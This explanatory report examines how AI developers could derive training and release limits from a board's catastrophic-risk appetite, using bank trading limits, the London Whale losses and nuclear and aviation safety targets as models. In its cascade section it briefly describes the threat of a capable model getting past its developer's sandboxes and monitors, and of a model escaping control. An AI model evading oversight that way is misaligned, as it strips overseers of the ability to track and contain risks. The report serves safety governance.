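# From risk appetite to operational limits: how AI developers could turn "low catastrophic risk" into rules for training and release

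## What a risk appetite is and what it means to derive limits from it

A risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation's board says it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. The term is used in corporate risk management, and financial regulators have written detailed guidance on it. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the international Financial Stability Board, ties a firm's appetite to its business plan and to its risk capacity, the most risk its resources would let it bear. Some companies that build the most capable AI systems now make a similar statement, that they will keep the risk of catastrophe low, and their staff then have to work out what it permits when a model is ready to train or release.

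Suppose a charity runs a town swimming pool. Its trustees want children to learn to swim, which involves some risk, so they accept scrapes, swallowed water and an occasional rescue, but only a very small chance that anyone drowns. That is their risk appetite. It is too vague for anyone to tell whether the manager has exceeded it, so the trustees add a risk tolerance, which is the most risk of a particular kind that they will accept, stated precisely enough to exceed. They might set it at a one-in-10,000 chance of a drowning in any year. A lifeguard can't observe that probability, so the manager gives her limits, which are values or conditions that staff can check and that require a set response. For example, there may be no more than 25 swimmers per lifeguard, and everyone must get out when the water is too cloudy to see the drain. Even then, a child may drown while the lifeguard is looking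 the other way. The risk that remains after the precautions is the residual risk, and the trustees have to compare it with their tolerance of one in 10,000.

Sources use these terms differently. Rittenberg and Martens (2012), in *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite*, a guide for company boards, use "tolerance" for acceptable variation around an objective, while the Financial Stability Board uses only "appetite" and "limits". Whatever the terms, there is a gap between a sentence that a board can agree on and a condition that a lifeguard can check.

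A risk appetite can be large. Rittenberg and Martens describe a defence contractor that staked its survival on a new military truck. The directors had debated the risk at length, and the fall in the share price showed that investors knew about it. A developer's board deciding how much catastrophic AI risk to accept is in a different position, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm own no shares in the company and take no part in the decision.

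Boards put a risk appetite into words because staff make most decisions and need rules that serve the board's intention. Rittenberg and Martens argue that skipping the discussion of risk appetite means assuming that "everyone will understand vague comments". They blame the financial crisis partly on firms that had set objectives without saying how much risk they would accept or who was responsible for it. In the Financial Stability Board's division of labour, the directors approve the risk appetite statement, and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer translate it into constraints for each part of the business. GARP (2025), an association of risk professionals, adds that the board or the chief executive should approve the statement in advance, so that managers can compare actual risk with an existing threshold.

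### Frontier developers and their if-then rules

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Many of them publish a frontier safety policy, a document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first policy that September. Sixteen companies promised policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, December 2025) compares twelve policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere.

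Most of these policies rest on rules of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y is required." X is a capability threshold, meaning a described level of ability. Y can be any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. For instance, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong security for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It also requires safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access to the model.

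Y can also be a halt in development or an argument. OpenAI had not yet specified what protection would be enough for its higher "Critical" thresholds, so its rule was to halt further development until it had. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Y is mostly an argument. Earlier versions listed the controls for each level of capability, but Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models. It now recommends that a developer whose model passes a threshold make a strong case that, for example, small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it.

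Developers do reach these thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

### The chain, and the test of a cascade

An if-then rule specifies what staff must do, but not why the threshold is set at that level or why the required action is enough. To explain both, someone has to connect the rule to the risk that the board accepts. The full connection has eight links.

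1. Statement: the board starts from the company's aims and the harm its models could do to other people, and writes down how much catastrophic risk it accepts.
2. Measurable level of risk: executives take the board's sentence and turn it into a level that an assessor could find the company to have exceeded.
3. Share for each threat: risk staff take the total and divide it among threat models, the specific accounts of how a model could lead to catastrophe, so that each has a maximum of its own.
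4. Capability threshold: specialists take one threat's share, ask what an attacker or a misbehaving model would need to be able to do, and describe the ability at which an unprotected model would exceed the share.
5. Required safeguard: engineers take a model past the threshold and work out how much protection would bring its residual risk back inside the share.
6. Release criterion: whoever decides on release receives the test results for the model and its safeguards, and gives a yes or a no.
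7. Stop condition: staff who watch models already in training or use take in new evidence, and order a halt when it no longer supports the earlier yes.
8. Report back to the board: risk staff collect the residual risk from every threat, with every limit that anyone broke or set aside, and give the directors a total to compare with their own statement.

Deriving lower limits from the top in this way produces a cascade. The cascade is genuine if the statement at the top holds whenever staff keep every lower limit. The Financial Stability Board asks for much the same from banks. A bank's limits must be tight enough to keep risk-taking within its appetite, and the bank must be able to split up its measures and add them together again.

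Suppose the pool's trustees divide their accepted total risk of one in 10,000, giving half to public sessions, a quarter to lessons and a quarter to people who climb the fence at night. If the manager keeps each risk within its share, the total cannot exceed one in 10,000. The general condition is *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *A*, where *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the residual risks from *n* threats and *A* is the accepted total. The sum is a safe upper limit on the total risk even when the threats are connected, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

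This can still fail in two ways. First, the list may be incomplete. A manager who never thought of the fence could keep to every daytime limit and still run a pool where a drowning is more likely than the trustees accept. Second, an estimate may ignore how one threat increases another. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long stretches might get past the company's sandboxes and monitors, compromising the company's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. A safeguard against biological misuse that relies on those monitors would then be less effective than its tests had suggested.

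None of this requires a probability, and people dispute whether an AI developer can honestly give one. The Financial Stability Board lets banks assess risks qualitatively when they are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation, provided that the limit is still measurable. When the top statement is in words, passing the test requires an argument, rather than a calculation, that staying within the limits would keep the statement true.

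A list of good practices is different from a set of limits derived from a risk appetite. The pool might have certified lifeguards, a first-aid kit, a sign against running and a yearly inspection, all of them worth having. But unless someone derived these measures from the accepted chance of a drowning, the charity can't tell whether they are enough, or which it could drop if money ran short.

The elements common to published AI policies look more like a list than a cascade from risk appetite to limits. METR defines a frontier safety policy as a protocol for keeping risk at an acceptable level, but the nine shared elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* do not include a statement of what that level is. They start one step below it, with capability thresholds (in nine of the twelve policies). The rest are protection of model weights (eleven), deployment safeguards (all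 twelve), conditions for halting deployment (nine) or development (eight), testing, accountability and updates.

Some of the content also came from other companies. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew partly on Meta's policy when setting its criteria for which capabilities to track. Borrowing a good idea is fine, but the Financial Stability Board tells banks not to base limits strictly on comparison with their peers. The same advice applies to AI developers, because a rival's rule reflects the risk that rival was willing to take.

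### Two phrases that stand in for an appetite

Anthropic and OpenAI each use a phrase that serves as a risk appetite statement. Anthropic writes of keeping catastrophic risks "reliably low", and OpenAI promises not to deploy its very capable models until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks of severe harm.

Anthropic's phrase describes the goal of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its previous policy committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

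For its own models, Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months that analyzes the risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. This comparison sets no maximum risk. A large enough benefit could justify almost any risk, so nobody can derive a limit from the comparison without first deciding how much risk is too much. Anthropic comes closer to setting a maximum with a promise that applies only while it has a clear lead over its competitors with a model that can automate AI research. In that case, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

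OpenAI's phrase is a commitment about its own models. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no figure for how likely such harm may be. The only standard for likelihood is the word "sufficiently", and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, judges for each deployment whether the safeguards meet it.

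OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The framework requires residual risk to fall within "acceptable levels", with appropriate safety margins, but again states no level. Its threshold for harm is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and it does not derive them from a common statement of the risk it accepts.

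This wording may change. OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said that the company was working on a framework to codify the practice.

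The two companies also differ in who approves the text. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect directors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The same executive accepts any residual risk when OpenAI releases a model. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Material updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework* go to that committee, and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, "for oversight".

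Anthropic's directors approve its policy, as a bank's directors approve its risk appetite statement, but the policy sets no ceiling on risk. At OpenAI, executives both set the standard and apply it, though the board can intervene. That arrangement would be acceptable under GARP's account, which allows the chief executive to be the ultimate owner of a risk, but not under the Financial Stability Board's.

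None of the three documents contains or refers to a separate statement in which a board says how much catastrophic risk it accepts. Either board may have a private one.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026), an OpenAI director, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described the numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. A bank would treat an estimate like this as part of its risk profile, which describes the risk it is running now. Its risk appetite is the level of risk it would accept, stated as a number or in words. Christiano does not say what level he would accept.

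## How banks turn a board's appetite into limits on desks and traders

Large banks limit what their traders may do each day, and supervisors expect those limits to follow from a risk appetite the board has approved. Many banks were slow to connect the two. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board found that risk appetite frameworks precise enough to act on and measure were not yet widely used, and in response it published principles for them in 2013.

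A small bank might have one desk for currencies and one for government bonds, where a desk is a team that trades one kind of asset. The bank's limits pass down through five levels.

1. Board: the directors state that trading must not cost the bank more than $200 million, even in a severe market crisis.
2. Whole firm: the chief executive and chief risk officer set a $200 million limit on the loss in a simulated crisis. They add a limit of $15 million on what the bank could lose on a bad but ordinary day, which staff can check far more often.
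3. Business line: the head of trading takes responsibility for keeping the trading business within both limits.
4. Desk: the head of trading allows each desk a bad day of up to $10 million.
5. Trader: the head of each desk gives every trader a smaller limit, a list of permitted products and a maximum position.

The Financial Stability Board says that this allocation takes judgement and needs information from lower levels of the bank as well as orders from the top. If the bond desk finds more good business than its limit allows, it can ask for a higher limit. The bank can then transfer unused room from the currency desk, which keeps the total the same. The chief risk officer monitors this process independently of the people who run the desks.

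Whether two desk limits of $10 million each fit within an overall limit of $15 million depends on how the bank measures a bad day and how often the two desks' bad days coincide.

### Value at risk, and how two desks add up

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a given period at a given level of confidence. If a desk has a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million, the bank expects it to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. When daily results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average near zero, the formula is:

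VaR = 2.33 × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the daily results vary. The multiplier is 2.33 because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. A desk with a standard deviation of $4.3 million therefore has a VaR of about $10 million.

To combine the risks of two desks, the bank also needs the correlation between their results, *ρ*. It is 0 when the results are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in step.

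VaR(total) = √(VaR₁² + VaR₂² + 2*ρ* × VaR₁ × VaR₂)

If both desks use their full $10 million and their results are uncorrelated, the firm-wide figure is √(100 + 100), or $14.1 million, which is within the $15 million limit. If the results are perfectly correlated, it is $20 million. The figure passes the limit once the correlation exceeds 0.125. In a market panic investors sell many kinds of asset at once, so desks whose results were unrelated for years can lose money at the same time. To stay within the limit even then, a bank has to give each desk only $7.5 million and accept lower profits in ordinary years.

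VaR also doesn't measure how large losses could be on the days when they exceed it. Suppose a desk has a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion tomorrow and otherwise breaks even. Its 99% VaR is zero. If a second desk makes the same kind of bet independently, the chance that at least one of them loses is about 1.8%, so their combined VaR is $1 billion even though each desk reports zero. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* records a more general concern that VaR models may not adequately address potential risks.

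Many banks use past results instead of assuming a bell curve. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, averaged the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. For a bell curve, this average is almost the same as a 95% VaR, so the bank expected to lose more than that amount on 12 or 13 days a year. Banks check their models by comparing the expected number of such days with the actual number, which is called backtesting.

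### Other limits, and what happens when someone crosses one

Because VaR misses so much, banks also set other limits. A position limit caps how much of one instrument a trader may hold, and a concentration limit caps the exposure to one borrower, industry or market. A stress-loss limit caps the loss in an imagined crisis. JPMorgan tested its positions every week against events such as an oil crisis and a collapse in share prices. A stop-loss limit is based on actual losses. Once a desk's losses over a day or a month reach a set amount, the trader has to stop trading or cut the position.

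Any of these limits can be hard or soft. A trader who crosses a hard limit must reduce the position unless someone with authority grants an exception. Crossing a soft limit only requires people to review and discuss the position. In the *Concentration Limit Frameworks White Paper* (2024) from IACPM, an association of credit portfolio managers, most firms described their limits on concentrated lending as hard. At a majority of the firms, the board reviewed and approved the limits.

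The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes the bank's risk limits, which looked strict on paper. The chief executive and chief risk officer set the limits for the whole bank and regularly discussed them with a committee of directors. Each business unit's head and risk staff developed the unit's own limits in consultation with the bank's chief risk officer. Senior executives received VaR figures every day. When a unit exceeded a limit, the notice had to state by what amount and percentage, and for how many days.

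The written policy then required the unit to start reducing its exposure immediately, unless the people who had set the limit granted a "one-off approval", a temporary increase. For the most serious bankwide limits, both the chief executive and the chief risk officer had to approve the increase. In practice the limits were less strict. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that a breach should lead to a conversation, not an automatic sale.

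The Financial Stability Board wants the chief risk officer to tell the bank's board and chief executive promptly about any material breach that could take the bank outside its risk appetite. The chief executive should also have a policy for notifying the supervisor. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sets standards for large banks that include a separate section on handling breaches.

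### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for other purposes. In 2006 it began trading credit derivatives, contracts in which one side pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a company defaults on its debts. During 2011 the net face value of the office's credit derivatives portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion. The bank called the portfolio a hedge against its other credit risks but could not produce documents showing which risks the trades offset.

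In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling risky positions, but the traders instead bought new positions meant to offset the old ones. By the end of March 2012 the portfolio had reached $157 billion. Its trades were large enough to move prices, and other investors nicknamed the unknown buyer the London Whale. Bruno Iksil, a trader in the office's London branch, was making the trades.

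On 16 January the portfolio took the office over its VaR limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bankwide breach lasted four days. On 23 January risk staff asked Dimon and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, and each replied "I approve". Dimon later said that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk team. Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, raised the office's limit to $105 million, but the office exceeded that too within days.

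The staff who asked for a higher limit expected to need it only briefly, because a new VaR model was coming. Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders, had designed it at their manager's request, though he had never built a VaR model before. The bank approved it on 30 January, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million on the same positions.

The traders had an argument for replacing the old model. Losses should have exceeded its VaR on about a dozen days a year, but Hagan said they had not done so once in the previous year. This is fair evidence that the old model overstated risk in calm markets, but it does not show that the new one was right. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but this time its reviewers did very little testing. Hagan had to enter data into spreadsheets by hand each day. The bank later found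 a calculation error that had probably halved the volatility in the new model, and in May it went back to the old one.

A risk limit depends on how the risk is measured, so anyone who changes the measure has to reconsider the limit. When JPMorgan adopted the new model, it did not act on a recommendation to lower the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million. The model had halved the reported figure, so the $95 million limit now allowed about as much risk as a $190 million limit had before. On 6 April the portfolio's VaR was $68 million under the new model, below even the recommended limit, but would have been $192 million under the old one. An AI developer could make the same mistake by adopting a test on which its models score lower and leaving the capability threshold unchanged.

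The office had five kinds of limit, including VaR, and the portfolio exceeded them all. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of limits and advisories between January and April.

| Limit | What it measured | Breach in 2012 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit spread, 0.01 point | Loss if the price of default insurance rose by a hundredth of a percentage point | From 6 January | Staff proposed a higher limit, then replaced the measure in May |
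| VaR | Loss on a bad but ordinary day | From 16 January | Executives raised the limit, and the bank changed the model |
| Credit spread, 10% | Loss if the price of default insurance rose by a tenth | From 22 March | Drew stopped trading the next day |
| Stop-loss | Actual losses over one, five and twenty days | Five-day figure on 26 March | No forced sale |
| Stress loss | Loss in a simulated crisis | From 29 March | The breach continued through April |

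The office had a $5 million limit on how much the value of its positions could change when credit spreads moved by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). It exceeded this limit before any other, and by the widest margin. It was over by 100% in January, 270% in February and more than 1,000% in April. When Drew was notified of the breach in February, she replied that she had "no memory of this limit" and called it outdated. Her risk staff objected that the measure added up the positions as though credit spreads for safe and risky companies always moved by the same amount. The measure did have this flaw, but JPMorgan's investment bank already used a version that corrected it, and the office could have used it too in January.

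JPMorgan also had a model that estimated how much the portfolio might lose in a very bad year. In early March the office received an estimate of $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the office's senior market risk officer, told the head of credit trading that the numbers looked "like garbage". The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. The close match was partly luck, because the model estimated an extreme case. But the head of the bank's model group had traced the latest $3 billion increase in the estimate to $33 billion of new positions, so Weiland had something concrete to check. The office had no limit on this measure, so nobody was required to act on the estimate.

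Stop-loss limits depend on honest prices, although they should have been harder to dispute because they use actual losses. The traders had usually valued their positions near the middle of the range of market prices, but in late January they began choosing prices nearer the favourable end. By the end of March, this had kept about $500 million of losses out of the office's reports. When the bank calculated five-day and twenty-day losses, it also left out any day whose loss exceeded the one-day limit.

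Drew's order of 23 March kept the portfolio from growing, but nobody told the traders to start selling. By then, the office held an $82 billion position in one index of American companies, equal to 10 to 15 days of all trading in that index, and a quick sale would have driven the price against the bank. Losses rose from $719 million at the end of March to $2 billion in May and $4.4 billion by the end of June. JPMorgan's investment bank had concentration limits for the same instruments, and Hogan told the subcommittee that similar limits at the Chief Investment Office would have prevented a position of that size.

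### What failed in the cascade

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation poor. The bank's full review, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes, found that no limit applied specifically to the office's credit portfolio. The limits derived from the board's appetite therefore covered only the office's combined positions, and none capped how much of any one index Iksil, one of its traders, could buy.

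Even where limits were linked, a unit could stay within its limit while the level above was close to breaching its own, which a cascade should prevent. In April a risk officer warned that the whole bank was close to its VaR limit, although the office was within its own. Under the old model, the office alone would have exceeded the bankwide limit in every month from February to May.

Nobody clearly had the job of enforcing the limits. The office had no chief risk officer in 2011, and managers gave investigators different answers about who had held the post. Many had assumed it was Weiland, who said that enforcement was up to Drew. Drew supervised the traders, had an interest in their profits and could approve exceptions to the office's VaR limit. The new chief risk officer, who arrived in January, had worked for her in other roles and had never managed risk at the bank.

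Reporting to the board also failed. On 20 March Drew, Hogan and two other risk executives attended a meeting of the directors' risk committee but did not disclose the trading strategy, the mounting losses or the breaches. The directors therefore could not compare the risk in the portfolio with the risk they had meant to accept. The OCC had received routine reports of the breaches but did not ask about them.

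People dispute how much of this was Dimon's fault. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, complained that the bank's review was lenient towards its own chief executive. The subcommittee was harsher, and the emails support it on one point: Dimon knew the bank had exceeded its VaR limit and approved a higher one.

After the losses, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted 260 limits, including 29 for the credit portfolio. Any breach that exceeded a limit by more than 30% or lasted three days now had to be reported to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations doubted that this would help, because Dimon had received breach notices before. It preferred to require whoever receives a notice to investigate the cause, and the unit to get back under the limit within a few days without raising it. This rule will sometimes force a bank to obey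 a badly set limit, but it also stops traders from persuading the bank to raise a limit while they are breaching it, which was the more expensive problem at JPMorgan.

### The conditions that make the method work

To turn a board's risk appetite into limits on desks and traders, a bank needs a common unit of risk, frequent data, and positions that staff can reduce within hours. Catastrophic AI risk has no common unit and no frequent data, and an AI developer's staff can reduce only part of it that quickly.

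A bank measures losses on its currency and bond desks in dollars, so it can add up the desks' risks and lower one desk's limit to raise the other's. An AI developer can express the size of a catastrophe in deaths or dollars, as OpenAI does in its definition of severe harm. But it also needs the probability, and there is no agreed way to measure that for threats as different as a terrorist using a stolen model and a model escaping its developer's control. Without such a measure, staff cannot say how much they must reduce one risk to allow an increase in another.

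Banks also receive new prices every day, and within a year they can see whether losses exceeded VaR about as often as the model predicted. A developer cannot test a claimed one-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe this way. If the true chance were ten times higher, the company would still have a 97% chance of going thirty years without a catastrophe. It can collect frequent data on things such as test scores, attempted misuse and safeguard failures, but it then needs an argument connecting them to the chance of catastrophe. Nuclear regulators and aircraft certifiers also deal with disasters too rare for their probability to be estimated by counting, and they make that connection with engineering models of how parts fail.

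JPMorgan could no longer reduce its positions quickly once its portfolio had grown too large for the market. A developer can halt a training run, or cut off access to a model on its own servers, faster than JPMorgan could have sold its index position. But it cannot recall stolen or published weights, and stopping a model does not undo harm that has already begun. A limit on AI risk therefore has to take effect while the developer still controls the model, which may be long before anyone can observe a loss.

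## How nuclear and aviation rules derive engineering limits from a goal for rare disasters

Nuclear and aviation authorities set a goal for how rare deaths or accidents should be, then derive from it equipment targets that engineers can check before an accident happens.

### From a neighbour's risk to a damaged core

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, a phrase Congress left undefined. Until 1975, nobody had a method for calculating how much risk a reactor posed. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety objectives better. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the long argument that followed.

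Under the policy that the NRC adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should cause individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health". The NRC judged that an increase of 0.1% was low enough to meet this goal, and applied that figure to two risks. For the average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 expresses these goals as yearly chances of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

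Plant operators cannot observe chances that small, so the NRC uses surrogate targets, which engineers can check more easily than the real goal. It chose each target so that a plant that meets it should also meet the goal. The yearly chance of core damage, in which the fuel loses cooling and overheats, should be below 1 in 10,000 for each reactor. The yearly chance of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before the neighbours can evacuate, should be below 1 in 100,000.

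NRC staff used existing risk studies to find how rare a large early release had to be for a plant to meet the goal on prompt deaths. The release target of 1 in 100,000 matches the goal of 5 in 10 million if an average neighbour has about a 1 in 20 chance of dying in such a release. The target for core damage allows it ten times as often as a large early release. If core damage is as frequent as its target allows, the containment building must therefore prevent a large early release in nine cases out of ten.

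An earlier surrogate, proposed in the 1986 policy, was that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff spent years trying to define "large", but in 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the NRC dropped it. Its expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had warned about this and wanted each lower target to be consistent with the one above, simpler than it, and not so strict that it amounted to a new policy. An overly strict surrogate lets whoever writes the definition overrule the people who decided how much risk to accept.

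The NRC uses these numbers to judge whether its regulations are adequate and whether an operator may change a plant. It does not license plants by the numbers, because it considers the calculations too uncertain.

### Limits on changes to a plant

If an operator wants to test a pump less often, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 bases the decision on how much the change would increase the yearly chance of core damage.

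| Calculated increase in yearly chance | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, even if the operator has not calculated the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release are a tenth of these. Operators also need to track the cumulative effect of changes, because a hundred changes that each added 1 in a million would add up to the whole core damage target.

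The NRC deliberately avoids sharp boundaries between these bands because the calculations are not precise enough to separate a result just below a boundary from one just above it. Its reviewers examine a result more closely as it approaches a boundary. But when operators may approve their own changes, they must treat the boundaries as hard limits and ask the NRC for approval if a change would exceed them. AI developers approve their own releases, so the stricter rule is the relevant one for them.

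### One in a billion

The aviation figure comes from Concorde, the supersonic airliner that British authorities assessed in the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, gives the derivation in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from failures of aircraft systems, so the total from systems should be below 1 in 10 million per hour.
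3. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard together, which the authorities found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share.

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as losing all control of the rudder, regardless of its cause. The International Federation of Airworthiness and the FAA describe the second step differently. The Federation says that systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million hours and that the target of one was meant as an improvement. The FAA says the target only kept new aircraft about as safe as existing ones.

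The weak step is the assumption that an aircraft has 100 such conditions. If it had 300, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times what the authorities intended, and checking each condition individually would not reveal the excess. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

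The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is the binding rule behind the guidance. Its requirement is in words: a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one. A manufacturer starts by listing what each system does, how it could fail and how bad the result would be. The worse the result, the rarer it has to be:

- Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload: about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
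- Hazardous, such as a few deaths among the passengers: about 1 in 10 million.
- Catastrophic, meaning multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft: about 1 in a billion.

These figures determine how many backups a system needs and how often mechanics must inspect them. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup part fails about four times per million hours without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. By the end of that period, there is a 1 in 250 chance that it has already failed. The main part has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. Multiplying the two gives a one in a billion chance that both fail, which would look acceptable on its own. The design still does not comply, because the FAA also limits the chance of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000. Checking the part every 250 hours would bring it within that limit, and mechanics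 can follow that schedule without knowing how the risk target was set.

### Fault trees and the parts that fail together

Engineers use fault trees to estimate the probability of a disaster from the probabilities of smaller failures. A fault tree is a diagram with the disaster at the top and the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it below. If any one of several rare failures would be enough to cause the disaster, the analyst adds their probabilities. If several failures must happen together and are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

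The probabilities for nuclear plants come from decades of records. Ma (2025) reports in *System Study* that in 2024 the emergency diesel generators at American reactors failed to start on 8 of 3,828 attempts, or about 0.2% of the time. If failures were independent, two generators would both fail to start about once in 230,000 attempts. A realistic model must also include generators out for maintenance and equipment the generators share. With these included, Ma estimates that, averaged across plants that need one of two generators, emergency power fails to start about 9 times in 10,000.

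If such a plant loses grid power once every 20 years, its yearly chance of having no power from either source is 0.05 × 0.0009, or about 1 in 22,000. If that always damaged the core, it would use up nearly half of the 1 in 10,000 target. The NRC's advisers supported a rule of thumb that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of a target, so the operator would need another way to cool the reactor, such as a pump that runs on steam.

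In a common-cause failure, a single event or mistake disables several parts at once. Two generators may have the same faulty component, or the same mechanic may have serviced both incorrectly. If one in 20 generator failures has a cause that also disables the other generator, the chance that both fail to start rises from 1 in 230,000 to about 1 in 9,000. A third generator with the same weakness would barely reduce that chance. The NRC and FAA therefore want backups that are physically separate and, where possible, work in different ways. The FAA treats any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and it prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

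### Where the numbers failed

At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut off power from the grid, and the emergency generators started. Then a tsunami flooded the plant. Only one of its 13 generators could still supply power, and the cores of three reactors melted. In 2008, the owner had postponed measures to protect the plant against a tsunami. Multiplying the generators' individual failure rates would have made losing power from 12 of them at once look practically impossible.

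People disagree about whether core damage is more frequent than the calculations imply. Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would mean about two damaged cores. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, damaged five. At that rate, the chance of five or more independent cases is about 5%. But the three at Fukushima had one cause, and the chance of three or more accidents is about 32%. Chernobyl's design was also very different from an American reactor's. The record is a reason to distrust calculations that leave out floods and earthquakes, but it is too short to show that the American target has been missed.

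The calculations can also give inconsistent results. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which had the same owner and design. The first calculations estimated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, while later ones estimated that it was only twice as likely. The first difference is larger than the gap between the NRC's two surrogate targets. The group also found that a backup system for shutting down reactors had been much less reliable in practice than predicted.

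The calculations omit some risks. The NRC accepts that nobody can yet calculate how a company's management affects the risk at its plant. It relies partly on defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that if something unforeseen defeats one layer, another may still work. The 1986 goals also cover only deaths. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes around Fukushima, but the NRC has rejected adding a goal for contaminated land. Limits derived from a goal about deaths may do little to prevent other kinds of harm.

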